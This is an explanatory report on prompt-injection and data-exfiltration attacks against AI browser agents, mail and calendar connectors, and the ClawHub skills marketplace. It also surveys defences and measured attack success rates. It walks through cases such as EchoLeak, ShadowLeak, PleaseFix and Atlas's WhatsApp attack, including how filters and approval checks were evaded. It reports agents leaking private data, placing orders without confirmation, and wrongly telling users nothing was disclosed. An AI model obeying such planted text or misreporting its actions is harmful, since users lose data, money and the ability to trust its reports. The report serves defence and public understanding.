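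Anthropic took its browser extension, Claude in Chrome, from pilot to general release in a year. When it began testing the extension with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025, it acknowledged that it still had vulnerabilities to fix before a general release. By July 2026, every paid subscriber could use the beta. On 26 August, Anthropic dropped the beta label and let Claude act without approval for each step, according to its announcement *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. A classifier, a program trained to sort safe actions from unsafe ones, now checks each action before Claude carries it out.

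The new check compares sensitive actions, such as submitting a form or sending a message, with the user's original request, according to Clubic's *Sur Chrome, Claude Cowork peut désormais lire et interagir avec vos onglets*. Purchases and sharing personal data still need explicit permission. The check should help against planted text that makes the agent depart from the user's request. It may do less against a forged click, because the click itself supplies the request. If that request is to read the user's mail, then reading the mail would match it. Clubic mentions no change to the code that handles the click.

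The same weakness has affected software outside the browser. Anthropic's Dispatch feature let people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, which can run commands on a computer. In November 2026, Weizman, who had also found the Gemini panel flaw, showed in *ThisBash Escape* that an extension able to control claude.ai could use Dispatch to run code on the user's computer or another computer signed in to the same account. Weizman reports that Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but that other Claude features still let a website direct an agent on the user's machine.

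Comet is still in use and now runs on Android and iOS. On 27 November 2026, two users filed a proposed class action accusing Perplexity of collecting the address of every page they visited, even after they had turned off a tracking feature. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reported that Perplexity did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The lawsuit concerns the vendor's own conduct rather than an outside attack. But Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* points out that full addresses can contain search terms and account numbers, and one of the plaintiffs had used Comet for online banking.

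## Filling in forms, using passwords and paying

To book a flight, return a parcel or pay a bill, a browser agent mostly fills in forms. Forms are also convenient for attackers, because submitting one sends the data straight to whoever runs the website. An attacker who controls a form does not need an unusual method of extracting data, such as the image addresses Tenable used against ChatGPT.

### How an agent fills in a form

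Suppose a user asks an agent to return a kettle to an online shop. The agent's software opens the return page and gives the model a screenshot, the page's code, or both. The model uses each field's label and the surrounding text to identify what belongs there, then looks for the value. The reason for the return may be in the user's request, the address in the browser's saved details, and the order number in the user's shop account. The model then calls tools to type the values and click the submit button.

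A person filling in a form makes several checks, often without thinking about them. They may notice that the web address is wrong, wonder why a shop needs their date of birth, or leave a field blank. When an agent fills in the form, these checks happen only if the model makes them. The user may see only a message that the task is complete.

An agent may also see fields that its user can't. A page's code can include a completely transparent field with a label for screen readers. *PrivWeb* (2025) points out that an agent that processes the code can read information that never appears on the screen. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, Atlas and Claude for Chrome read passwords that were masked on the screen.

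### Invisible fields

*EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025) tested whether an attacker could exploit this difference. Its Environmental Injection Attack assumes that the attacker can alter a legitimate website. A dishonest developer could do this, as could someone who tampers with code that many developers use.

In the most successful version, the researchers added a transparent copy of a real field and labelled it as the right place for the agent to type, for example, the recipient's name. One second after the agent stopped typing, a script sent the text to the attacker and removed the copy. The agent then usually carried on with its task, so the user had little reason to suspect anything.

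The researchers tried this on saved copies of real websites, using 177 steps that involved invented personal data. They tested SeeAct, a research agent, running on one of three models. With OpenAI's GPT-4V, the attack worked in 70% of steps when the copied field was just above the real one, but only 4% when it was at the bottom of the page. Warning the model about prompt injection made almost no difference. VirusTotal, a service that checks files and websites for malicious code, flagged none of the altered pages.

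The 70% figure overstates how much the agent adds to the danger. An attacker who can alter a website can already use an ordinary script to copy whatever people type into it. Such a script can't get the user's full request to the agent, which may include travel plans or other details that the form does not require. Liao and colleagues tried to steal this too, and at first failed every time because SeeAct decided what to type by looking at a screenshot, where the planted text was invisible. When they made the text faintly visible, the attack worked in up to 16% of steps with GPT-4V and never with the other two models.

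These rates are out of date because GPT-4V is several generations old. The researchers also tested single steps on saved pages instead of whole tasks on live websites, and they considered web agents unready for real use at the time.

### Forms that require missing information

A newer test shows that a form can extract private data without hidden fields or planted commands. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a summary with the information for a task but left out one item the form required, such as an order number. The agents could find the item in records that the user had not offered for the task, but opening those records also brought their other contents into the agent's context. The form then suggested, in visible text, that extra details would help avoid delays.

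The researchers built four tasks: a job application, a product return, a travel booking and a medical form. Across three agent systems and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, unauthorised disclosure averaged about 37%. Their main score combines how many kinds of private data the agent submitted with how sensitive they were. It counts only forms that the agent completed correctly. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on the product return, the score was 0% when the summary was complete and 58% when an item was missing.

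The form's wording also mattered on its own. When agents had all the ordinary records for the product return, replacing a neutral form with a persuasive one raised the score from 3% to 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0% to 86% for GPT-5.4. Three other models disclosed nothing, but they often failed to complete the return. Each figure comes from only ten runs.

Some of the data belonged to other people, such as travel companions, relatives and job referees, who had not agreed to share it. But the researchers counted every optional field as unauthorised, and some users might willingly fill in a few of them. The missing item also didn't always cause a leak. In the job application, three models invented an email address instead of looking for the real one, so they failed the task but disclosed nothing.

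Telling agents which records and fields they could use was a poor defence. They completed only 30% of tasks and still disclosed unauthorised data in 77% of those. A check on each field just before submission removed over 96% of unauthorised disclosures without further reducing the number of completed tasks. A vendor using such a check would need to know what each form legitimately requires, which the researchers had settled in advance for their four tasks.

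Users can't rely on the agent to tell them about a leak afterwards. *AgentTell* (2026) studied cases in which an agent's choices on one website revealed something private it had read on another, without anyone having planted an instruction. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent's final message wrongly told the user that it had disclosed no personal or account information.

### Fake shops and phishing pages

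An agent can also fill in an ordinary form on a criminal's website. Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes tests of Comet from August 2025. Guardio, which sells protection against online scams, used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart shop with a single prompt. It opened the shop in Comet and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Comet added the watch to the cart, filled in the saved address and card details, and placed the order without asking for confirmation.

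In other runs, Comet treated the site as suspicious and refused, or asked the user to complete the purchase. Guardio did not publish how often each outcome occurred, so the test shows that the fake shop could fool Comet but not how likely this was. The test also started with the user on the fake site. This is realistic for someone who has followed an advertisement, but it leaves out the chance that an agent searching for a watch would have chosen a real shop.

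Guardio's second test used a real phishing page that imitated the bank Wells Fargo and had been online for several days. Guardio sent the link in an email from a new address with no connection to the bank. Comet marked the email as a task from the bank, opened the link and prompted the user to enter their login details. The user never saw the sender's address, and the request seemed to come from their own assistant.

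A third test did use planted instructions. A page with a fake "prove you are human" check contained hidden text telling the agent it could solve the check by clicking a button. Comet clicked the button, which downloaded a harmless file. An attacker could have supplied malware instead.

Guardio warned that scammers could keep testing a scam on the same AI model their victims use until it worked. Guardio later tricked Perplexity's Comet browser into falling for a phishing scam in under four minutes by exploiting the way its agent reasons about its actions, according to NJIT's *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam*.

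### From a calendar invitation to files and passwords

In March 2026, the security company Zenity disclosed PleaseFix, a family of attacks on browser agents. Two proofs of concept against Comet began with a calendar invitation. The invitation looked normal at the top but contained instructions for the agent further down, where few people would scroll. The user only had to ask Comet to accept the meeting.

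The first post in Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* series describes how the instructions sent Comet to the attacker's website. The site presented opening files on the user's computer as part of accepting the meeting. Comet found a file of passwords, read it, and sent out the contents by opening a web address with them added to the end. In one version, Comet warned the user only after it had sent the data, and in another it gave no warning.

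Zenity researcher Stav Cohen explained in CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities* that ordinary browsers can also open local files, but only when the user explicitly chooses to. Comet opened them on its own, based on what it inferred the task required. Zenity calls the underlying mistake "intent collision", in which the model merges the user's request and the attacker's instructions into one plan.

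The second attack used 1Password, a password manager that works with Comet through a browser extension. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* post on this attack explains that the extension could stay unlocked for up to eight hours by default, and during that time it automatically signed the browser in to the user's vault on the web. Comet opened the vault, revealed a password and sent it to the attacker. In a longer version, Comet also changed the 1Password account's password and sent out the secret key needed to log in from a new device.

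The attack worked without breaking 1Password's encryption or login system, which protect the vault from outsiders, because Comet already had access through the owner's session. A second login step, such as a code from a phone, would have stopped the attacker from logging in to the account, but not from stealing individual passwords through Comet.

Zenity reported the file attack on 22 October 2025 and the password attack on 3 November. Perplexity rated the file attack critical and blocked its agent from opening local files. Zenity confirmed in February 2026 that the block worked. Help Net Security reported in *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* that Perplexity had addressed the browser problem before Zenity published its findings. But Zenity later got past the file block twice by writing file addresses in forms the filter did not recognise, according to Zenity's *PleaseFix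 Vulnerabilities*.

The password attack led mainly to new settings. 1Password, which did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability in its product, let users turn off automatic sign-in and require confirmation before the extension fills in a password. Perplexity improved its detection of planted instructions, made Comet ask for confirmation more often, and let users block the agent from chosen websites. Blocking the agent from 1Password would have stopped the whole attack. But when Zenity published its findings, users had to turn on this block and both of 1Password's new settings themselves.

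### WhatsApp messages and an Amazon order

Zenity presented a wider study at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026. The study found more than 20 flaws in products from five vendors. The table shows some of the demonstrations.

| Browser agent | What Zenity made it do |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Message all of a user's WhatsApp contacts; prepare an unauthorised Amazon order |
| Claude in Chrome | Send out Gmail messages; share a whole Google Drive; take over Slack, X and Claude accounts |
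| Comet | Send out files and passwords; give the attacker control of the computer |
| Copilot in Edge | Leak the user's browsing history; corrupt a database |
| Gemini in Chrome | Delete servers in a cloud account; give the attacker control of the computer |

Zenity sells security for AI agents and gave no success rates. It could also refine each attack on its own accounts until the attack worked, but a real attacker could do the same and might then need only one attempt against the victim.

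Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes an attack on Atlas, which Zenity considered the best protected of the browsers it had tested. The attacker planted a comment under a popular post on X. When the user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned there, the comment led Atlas to the attacker's site. Instructions on the site made Atlas open WhatsApp, where the user was logged in, and send every contact a phishing message inviting them to sign up for the same newsletter. The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* explained that the attack could spread if the contacts also gave the task to a vulnerable agent.

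Atlas had four safeguards against this, all of which depended on a model's judgement. It checked pages for signs of malicious content, looked for planted instructions, checked whether the user wanted to act on a sensitive site, and was instructed to ask before sending messages. Zenity got past the safeguards by spreading out its instructions, writing them in a language that the filters handled less well, and presenting the messages as a harmless test that the user had already approved.

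A second attack began the same way but sent Atlas to Amazon. Atlas put a tablet in the cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's, but it always stopped at the final purchase button. Zenity tried for a couple of days to get past this limit and failed, because it was in Atlas's code and did not depend on the model. Zenity then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order. Rufus wrongly described the tablet as an Xbox, but it placed the order and charged the user's card.

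Rufus worked as Amazon intended when it accepted a request from a logged-in customer's browser. Atlas's limit also worked, but it restricted clicking a button rather than making a purchase. A reliable limit would have to apply to the purchase itself. For example, Amazon could require customers to confirm outside the browser before it ships to a new address.

Zenity reported both attacks on 11 January 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged the risk on 17 February. Zenity says there is no patch, because the weakness comes from an agent's basic function of reading content and acting on it. But an OpenAI spokesperson said it had "deployed an update to address the issue" earlier in the year, and that the same protections covered the browser in the new ChatGPT app. Both statements could be true, since an update can stop the demonstrated attacks without removing the underlying weakness.

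### Why people approve by reflex

Vendors often rely on the user to catch what the model misses. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several ways to do this. An agent may ask for approval before each action, ask once for approval of a whole plan, or work freely within set limits and ask only when it needs to exceed them. Some products also let the user edit an action before approving it.

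Frequent approval requests soon become a burden. In a hypothetical case, an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 5,000 is harmful, so the user sees a harmful request about once every 100 days. Spending ten seconds on each request would take about 14 hours over that period. Approving without reading is almost always harmless, so experience encourages the user to keep doing it.

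People behaved this way long before AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research that found few phone users paid attention to or understood the permissions an app requested at installation, and that people tended to accept familiar-looking consent notices without evaluating them. Well-designed warnings were more effective, so the habit is not inevitable.

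*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found similar evidence for agents that work with files. It examined 290 reports, and weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions went ahead with automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. The sample includes only problems that people reported, so it can't show how often approval works.

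A vendor could make the problem worse by building a system that learns from past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may approve repeatedly out of habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. A system that treats these approvals as trust would ask for permission less and less often. The study suggests giving stronger warnings about actions that are hard to undo. An agent could then search for flights without interruption but would always stop before paying for one.

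Products that don't ask the user usually let software decide. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 research proposals and five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between repeated requests and automatic checks they could not inspect, according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Automatic checks also miss some harmful actions.

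Even an attentive user can't reject an action that the agent takes without asking. Atlas's rule to ask before sending a message was an instruction to the model, so planted text could make the model skip it. Zenity's attack on Claude also worked in the mode in which Claude is supposed to ask before acting. Approval is more reliable when ordinary software enforces it and shows the request in a window that the agent can't see or click.

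### One-time cards and hidden passwords

Vendors can also limit a user's losses by having the agent pay with a one-time card, a card number that a bank or payment company issues for a single purchase, usually with a spending limit. If Comet had given one to Guardio's fake shop, the scammer could have taken the price of the watch and learned the user's home address, but could not have used the number again. A one-time card would not have helped with the Amazon order if the user's ordinary card was saved in their Amazon account.

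Software can similarly enter a password without showing it to the model, so a hijacked model can't reveal it. ChatGPT's private login screen works this way. 1Password's feature for Claude shows each request for login details in 1Password's own desktop app. The user chooses which logins to release, and Claude can use them only until that session ends. The app treats everything in the request as an unverified claim and displays it as plain text, so a planted instruction cannot make the request look like part of 1Password.

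This access is much narrower than Comet's, where one unlocked extension opened the whole vault for hours. But even if the password is hidden, an agent that is logged in can do most of what the user can do on that site. In the WhatsApp and Amazon attacks, the user had logged in before the agent started.

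## Connected mail, calendars and third-party add-ons

A connector lets an assistant read a user's mail, calendar or files, all of which can contain text from other people. A stranger's text can therefore reach the assistant without the assistant opening a web page, as a browser agent would have to. Installing an add-on can also bring an attacker's instructions into the assistant.

### What a connector permits

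When a user connects Gmail to ChatGPT, Google shows a consent screen listing what ChatGPT may do, such as read or send mail. If the user agrees, Google issues an access token, a code that OpenAI's software sends with later requests so the user doesn't have to log in each time. The permission usually lasts until someone withdraws it, so a person who connects their mail to find one delivery date may still be giving ChatGPT access to their whole mailbox months later.

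The user gives the AI product permission to read their mailbox, but anyone who knows the address can send messages to it. The consent screen covers the whole mailbox, without separating a colleague's messages from a stranger's. An attacker can also put content into other connected services by sharing a file, commenting on a programming project or sending a calendar invitation.

Workplace connectors can also bypass individual permissions. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that an agent in Slack generally uses a shared connection or one set up by the agent's builder, because each person who asks a question can't be stopped to log in there. Someone in the channel could therefore get an answer drawn from files they have no right to open.

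### EchoLeak: from an email to a leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. Only people inside an organisation can use its Copilot, but outsiders can email those people. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, found that a single email could make Copilot leak private data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the attack worked.

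The email first had to get past a classifier that Microsoft had trained to recognise prompt injection. Aim Labs addressed the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot, and the classifier did not block them.

Copilot then had to retrieve this email from the mailbox, and it retrieves only material that seems relevant to a question. Aim Labs wrote one long email with many sections, each presented as a guide to a different workplace subject, such as leave or staff onboarding. Every section contained the same instructions, so questions on various subjects could bring them into Copilot's context.

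The instructions told Copilot to take the most sensitive information in its context and add it to a web address. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed links written in a less common format. The same gap let images through, and browsers load images without a click.

Copilot's web page still blocked images from the attacker's server because it allowed them only from approved domains. Microsoft Teams was an approved domain, and one Teams service would fetch any address passed to it. The victim's browser sent the request to Teams, which forwarded it to the attacker's server with the stolen data inside. An earlier version of the attack used SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, and required the victim to accept an invitation, while the Teams version only required the victim to ask Copilot an ordinary question. In the email, the attacker also asked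 the "recipient" never to refer to it, so Copilot's answer did not show where the instructions came from.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, without customers having to act, and published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call the exploit the first "real-world" one of its kind, where "real-world" refers to the product under attack. The exploit was a proof of concept, and Microsoft confirmed that it had affected no customers.

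Aim has given conflicting accounts of whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Labs' question-and-answer page, *EchoLeak*, states that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external email. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches introduced such options, which might explain the difference. Ignoring external email closes this route, but Copilot then can't help with messages from customers.

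### Calendar invitations that opened windows

A planted instruction can also make an assistant operate physical devices. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used their own accounts to demonstrate 14 attacks on Google's Gemini assistants. In the best-known attacks, the attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. The title entered Gemini's context when the user asked about upcoming events.

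Google had divided Gemini into a central model and several specialised agents, including one for the calendar and one for home devices. Each agent had a private context, and only the central model could start another agent, so a hijacked calendar agent could not switch on the boiler on its own. But the calendar agent passed its list of events, including the malicious title, to the central model. Tenable had exploited the same kind of weakness to get from SearchGPT to ChatGPT.

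The invitation's title contained instructions for Gemini to wait until the user typed a common word such as "thanks". Gemini then opened the windows, started the boiler or turned on the lights. Rehberger had used a similar delay to make Gemini save false memories. On Android phones, other invitations made Gemini start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, or open a web page that revealed their location.

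A user's Google Calendar settings determine whether a stranger's invitation reaches the calendar. The calendar can accept invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds by email. Limiting it to known senders would not stop a former partner or a colleague, whom the researchers considered likely attackers.

Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. They scored likelihood by how easy an attack is, including the skill, equipment and time it needs, without using data on how often attacks are attempted. Their rating is therefore consistent with the view of a Google security director, quoted by Second Thoughts in 2025, that real prompt-injection attacks were "exceedingly rare".

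Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. By late June, Google had added classifiers to detect planted instructions, confirmations for sensitive actions, and stricter handling of links. The researchers estimated that mitigations could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

### ShadowLeak: data leaving from OpenAI's servers

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on ChatGPT's deep research mode when it had access to both Gmail and the web. The attacker's email looked like a message about a company restructuring. It contained hidden instructions for the agent to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox and submit them to a supposed compliance system. When the user asked for a report on the day's emails, the agent found the details and opened the attacker's URL with the data in it.

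In EchoLeak, the victim's browser made the request, so an employer monitoring its network could have recorded it, although it would have looked like Microsoft Teams traffic. In ShadowLeak, the agent's browsing tool ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request never crossed the employer's network and nothing appeared on the user's screen. Links and images were subject to the url_safe check, but Radware saw no comparable restriction on where the agent could connect.

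The agent refused direct requests to send personal data, and early attempts to disguise them also failed. Radware had more success after telling the agent to retry failed connections. Finally, the email asked the agent to encode the data first, supposedly for security. This version worked every time in repeated tests, though Radware does not say how many it ran.

Radware reported ShadowLeak to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September. After the fix, ChatGPT could open web addresses only exactly as it had received them, so it could not add stolen data to them. Radware's follow-up, *ZombieAgent*, describes an attacker's email that got around this restriction with the letter-by-letter method Tenable had used through Bing.

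OpenAI had also stopped ChatGPT from using memory once it had used a connector in the same conversation. Radware found that ChatGPT could still use memory first and then a connector. An attacker could use a shared file to plant a memory telling ChatGPT to read a particular email from the attacker before every reply, and that email contained the instructions to leak data. In another variant, ChatGPT sent email addresses from the inbox to the attacker's server, which mailed the same attack to each address.

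All four attacks in the table were proofs of concept.

| Attack | What the user does | What happens | From report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asks Copilot a work question | The user's browser sends data out through Microsoft Teams | About four months |
| Gemini invitations | Asks about events, then says "thanks" | Gemini operates home devices or phone apps | About four months at most |
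| ShadowLeak | Requests a report on emails | OpenAI's servers open an address containing the data | About seven weeks |
| ZombieAgent | Asks ChatGPT to do something in Gmail | OpenAI's servers open prepared addresses that spell out the data | About 12 weeks |

### One link that built an agent

An attacker can also use connectors through an agent the victim never meant to create. In April 2026, OpenAI launched workspace agents, which company teams can build and share, according to Security Point Break's *OpenAI workspace agents push ChatGPT into enterprise team workflows* (2026). An employee describes the agent in a chat, and the Workspace Agent Builder sets up its instructions, connectors and schedule. OpenAI told companies that actions such as sending mail would require human approval by default, but that whoever built the agent could change this.

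Zenity Labs found that a link to the agent builder could carry instructions, which the builder submitted as soon as the page opened. The victim had to be logged in, have access to workspace agents and have at least one authorised connector. After one click, the builder created an agent, attached the existing connectors, turned off approval for Outlook and published the agent. No new consent screen appeared because the victim had already approved the connectors. A preview function, meant for testing, immediately ran the agent on the victim's real accounts.

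The link also scheduled the agent to run every five minutes and look for emails from the attacker. Each email could contain a new task, and the agent mailed back the results. In the second part of its demonstration, Zenity Labs had the agent map the organisation, find employees' pay details and search Slack for passwords. The agent also used the victim's Teams account to send colleagues a link to a fake login page.

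In July 2025, after Tenable's report, OpenAI had already limited the automatic submission of questions contained in ChatGPT links. Nine months later, it launched a builder that again submitted text from a link. The consequences were worse this time because the text could also switch off the approval requests meant to catch a hijacked agent.

Zenity reported the flaw, which it named AgentForger, on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it four days later. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covered the flaw on 24 July. Zenity knows of no evidence that anyone used it in a real attack.

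### How fast OpenClaw spread

OpenClaw, the open-source assistant used in some of the memory tests, became popular in early 2026. It had previously been called Clawdbot and Moltbot. People talk to it through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Its add-ons, called skills, come mainly from the ClawHub marketplace.

The skills marketplace has grown quickly. The security company Koi (2026) counted 2,857 skills in its first audit, published at the start of February, and more than 10,700 by 16 February. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports over 56,000 by July. These figures count add-ons and may not track the number of users.

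Other researchers counted OpenClaw installations that strangers could reach over the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) says that OpenClaw accepts connections only from its own computer by default, and that its documentation recommends a protected connection for remote use. Some owners exposed it anyway, and Censys found 21,639 such installations on 31 January. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports that the security-rating firm Bitsight saw more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. A third firm, SecurityScorecard, found over 135,000, according to Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026).

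The counts don't form a single growth curve. Censys searched for pages titled "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control", so it would have missed installations with other titles. Its later count, 63,070 on 31 March, was less than half of SecurityScorecard's February figure, and longform.social attributes the gap to differences in timing and in what each company measured. None of these figures measures break-ins, because a stranger who can reach an installation may still be unable to control it.

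Flaws in OpenClaw made exposure more dangerous. The most prominent is CVE-2026-25253, which the security vendor Penligent links to the theft of access tokens. Penligent also lists "ClawJacked", an attack that starts from a malicious website. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reported that known exploits left installations open to takeover. These reports show that attackers could break in, but not how many did. Each owner has to update their own copy of OpenClaw.

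### Malicious skills in the marketplace

ClawHub hosts skills for AI agents. A skill is a package built around a text file that tells the agent how to do something, and some also include program code. Early in 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish one. Attackers uploaded hundreds that looked like useful tools but led to malware, in a campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc.

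*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examines a skill that was presented as a source of financial data but had no financial functions. Its text listed another program as a requirement and gave a download link. The agent passed these instructions on to the user, and the download was malware. The trick works partly because many legitimate programs require extra software and because the request comes from the user's own assistant.

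The Hacker News reported that 335 of the 341 malicious skills in Koi's first audit used false requirements like this to install Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords and other data from Macs. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that attackers also inflated download counts and ratings to push their skills above legitimate ones. This could affect the agent's choice as well as the user's, because a user can install a skill by asking for it in ordinary language, and if the request is ambiguous, OpenClaw picks the top search result.

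| Count by | Date in 2026 | Skills examined | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 2,857 | 341 (12%) |
| Antiy | By 5 February | Not stated | At least 1,184 |
| Koi | 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 (about 8%) |

Antiy, a Chinese security company, counted 1,184 malicious skills and traced them to only 12 accounts. Koi's later total was lower, so the two companies evidently counted differently. By Koi's count, the number of malicious skills more than doubled, but their share of the marketplace fell because the number of other skills grew faster.

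Nobody has published a reliable number of victims. The clearest evidence that machines were infected comes from a related attack on Axios, a library that many programs use to send web requests. An attacker stole the maintainer's publishing credentials and released a malicious version, which reached some OpenClaw installations. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports that security software detected traces of the malicious code running on affected computers. The code came with software that these installations depended on, not with a skill their owners had chosen.

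### Who checks an add-on

After the February reports, ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal and its own ClawScan, and blocking downloads of any marked malicious. Unit 42 studied the marketplace from February to May and still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two delivered password-stealing software for Macs. A third hid its malware in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. The security company JFrog had publicly exposed that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

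The other two did not need conventional malware. One posed as a financial adviser and fetched its recommendations from the publisher's website, with links that earned the publisher commission. The publisher could change the recommendations after installation, so passing a check on the first day would be weak evidence that later advice was safe. The other made agents pool cryptocurrency for a scheme whose operator bought a new token before they did, at the lowest price. ClawHub removed all five after Unit 42 reported them, and in June it added a partnership with Nvidia to analyse skills.

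*ASTELD* (2026) argues that code scanners are fundamentally insufficient because a skill can do harm through plain-language instructions alone. This limit is real, but it does not explain every miss. One of the password-stealing skills passed ClawHub's audit despite using the same false requirement as hundreds of skills in the original campaign. Scanners also produced widely different results across 67,453 submissions to ClawHub, so an attacker may need to get past only the scanner a marketplace relies on.

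An installed skill runs inside the agent with the agent's permissions. If the agent can read files, run commands and use the owner's logged-in accounts, so can the skill. A weather skill does not need the owner's mail, but OpenClaw does not automatically give it fewer permissions. ZeroClaw, a stricter program that uses the same skills, can limit which network commands they run. It also requires users to install the ClawHub client themselves.

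At companies using ChatGPT's workspace agents, administrators also choose which connected apps and actions are available, and can require a review before new actions become active. Someone running OpenClaw at home has to make these checks alone. Unit 42 recommends verifying the publisher and reading every line of a skill's source files, but few people who install an add-on by asking for it in a chat are likely to do that.

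## Defences and how well they work

Vendors can train the model to ignore planted instructions, filter out text that contains them, and limit what a hijacked model can do. Training and filters make attacks succeed less often but don't reliably stop them all. Strict limits can rule out some attacks, but they stop the assistant from doing some of what its user wants.

### Training the model to resist

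A vendor can train a model on tasks in which an email or web page contains a planted instruction, and reward it for finishing the user's task without following that instruction. This makes the model less likely to follow planted instructions. It will probably resist familiar kinds of attack better than new ones, so the vendor needs to train it on many varied examples of attacks.

OpenAI gets many of the attacks it uses in training from GPT-Red, a model trained to attack its other models. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red is rewarded when it makes a defending model fail. The defending models are rewarded for resisting and finishing their tasks, so both have to keep improving. OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train every release since GPT-5.3.

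GPT-Red, an AI that OpenAI uses to attack its own models, found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in its office. GPT-Red made the agent offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

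Training on these attacks made some of them much less effective. The Fake Chain-of-Thought technique had worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but worked on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the attacker types into the chat. When the attacker's instructions were in content that an agent read, the attacks' average success rate was 3.77% against Sol and 2.94% against the least vulnerable GPT-5.6 model, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

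OpenAI reported a sixfold drop in failures on its hardest test of direct attacks, but little of that gain seems to have carried over to indirect attacks in an outside test by the security company Gray Swan. The test measures how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. In July 2026, the success rate was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

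### Filtering what goes in and out

In many of its products, Anthropic runs probes, which check the result of each tool call and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. Auto mode, which lets Claude work without approval for each step, adds a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. An attacker then has to get the instruction past the probes and the resulting action past the classifier. Microsoft also combines methods by marking untrusted text for the model and running a filter called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

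A filter can block only the attacks it detects. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier because its instructions were addressed to a human reader. A filter that checks each document separately can miss an attack split across documents, like the one on Devin. Chang and colleagues note that some defences run the agent on a test question with a known answer to check whether a document diverts it from the task. This test could miss an instruction that takes effect only when the user asks to pay an invoice.

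Attackers can also adapt to a filter, as they did in the memory tests. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported in *The attacker moves second* that adaptive attacks beat most of the twelve published defences they tested.

### What the published rates measure

In 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks on its browser agent succeeded 23.6% of the time without mitigations and 11.2% with them. Later that year, it reported a success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, against an attacker that tried and combined many known techniques. Anthropic did not claim to have solved the problem.

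The table shows more recent figures. Those for Claude and Gemini come from the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's September 2026 report on the model's safety tests. TechRepublic reported the GPT-5.6 figure in August.

| Model and setting | Did the attacker adapt? | Attempts | Attack success | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, browser | Not to this model; attacks developed on Opus 4.7 | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% of attempts | 0% |
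| Fable 5.1, controlling a computer through its screen | Yes, to the test scenarios | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts | 0.07% |
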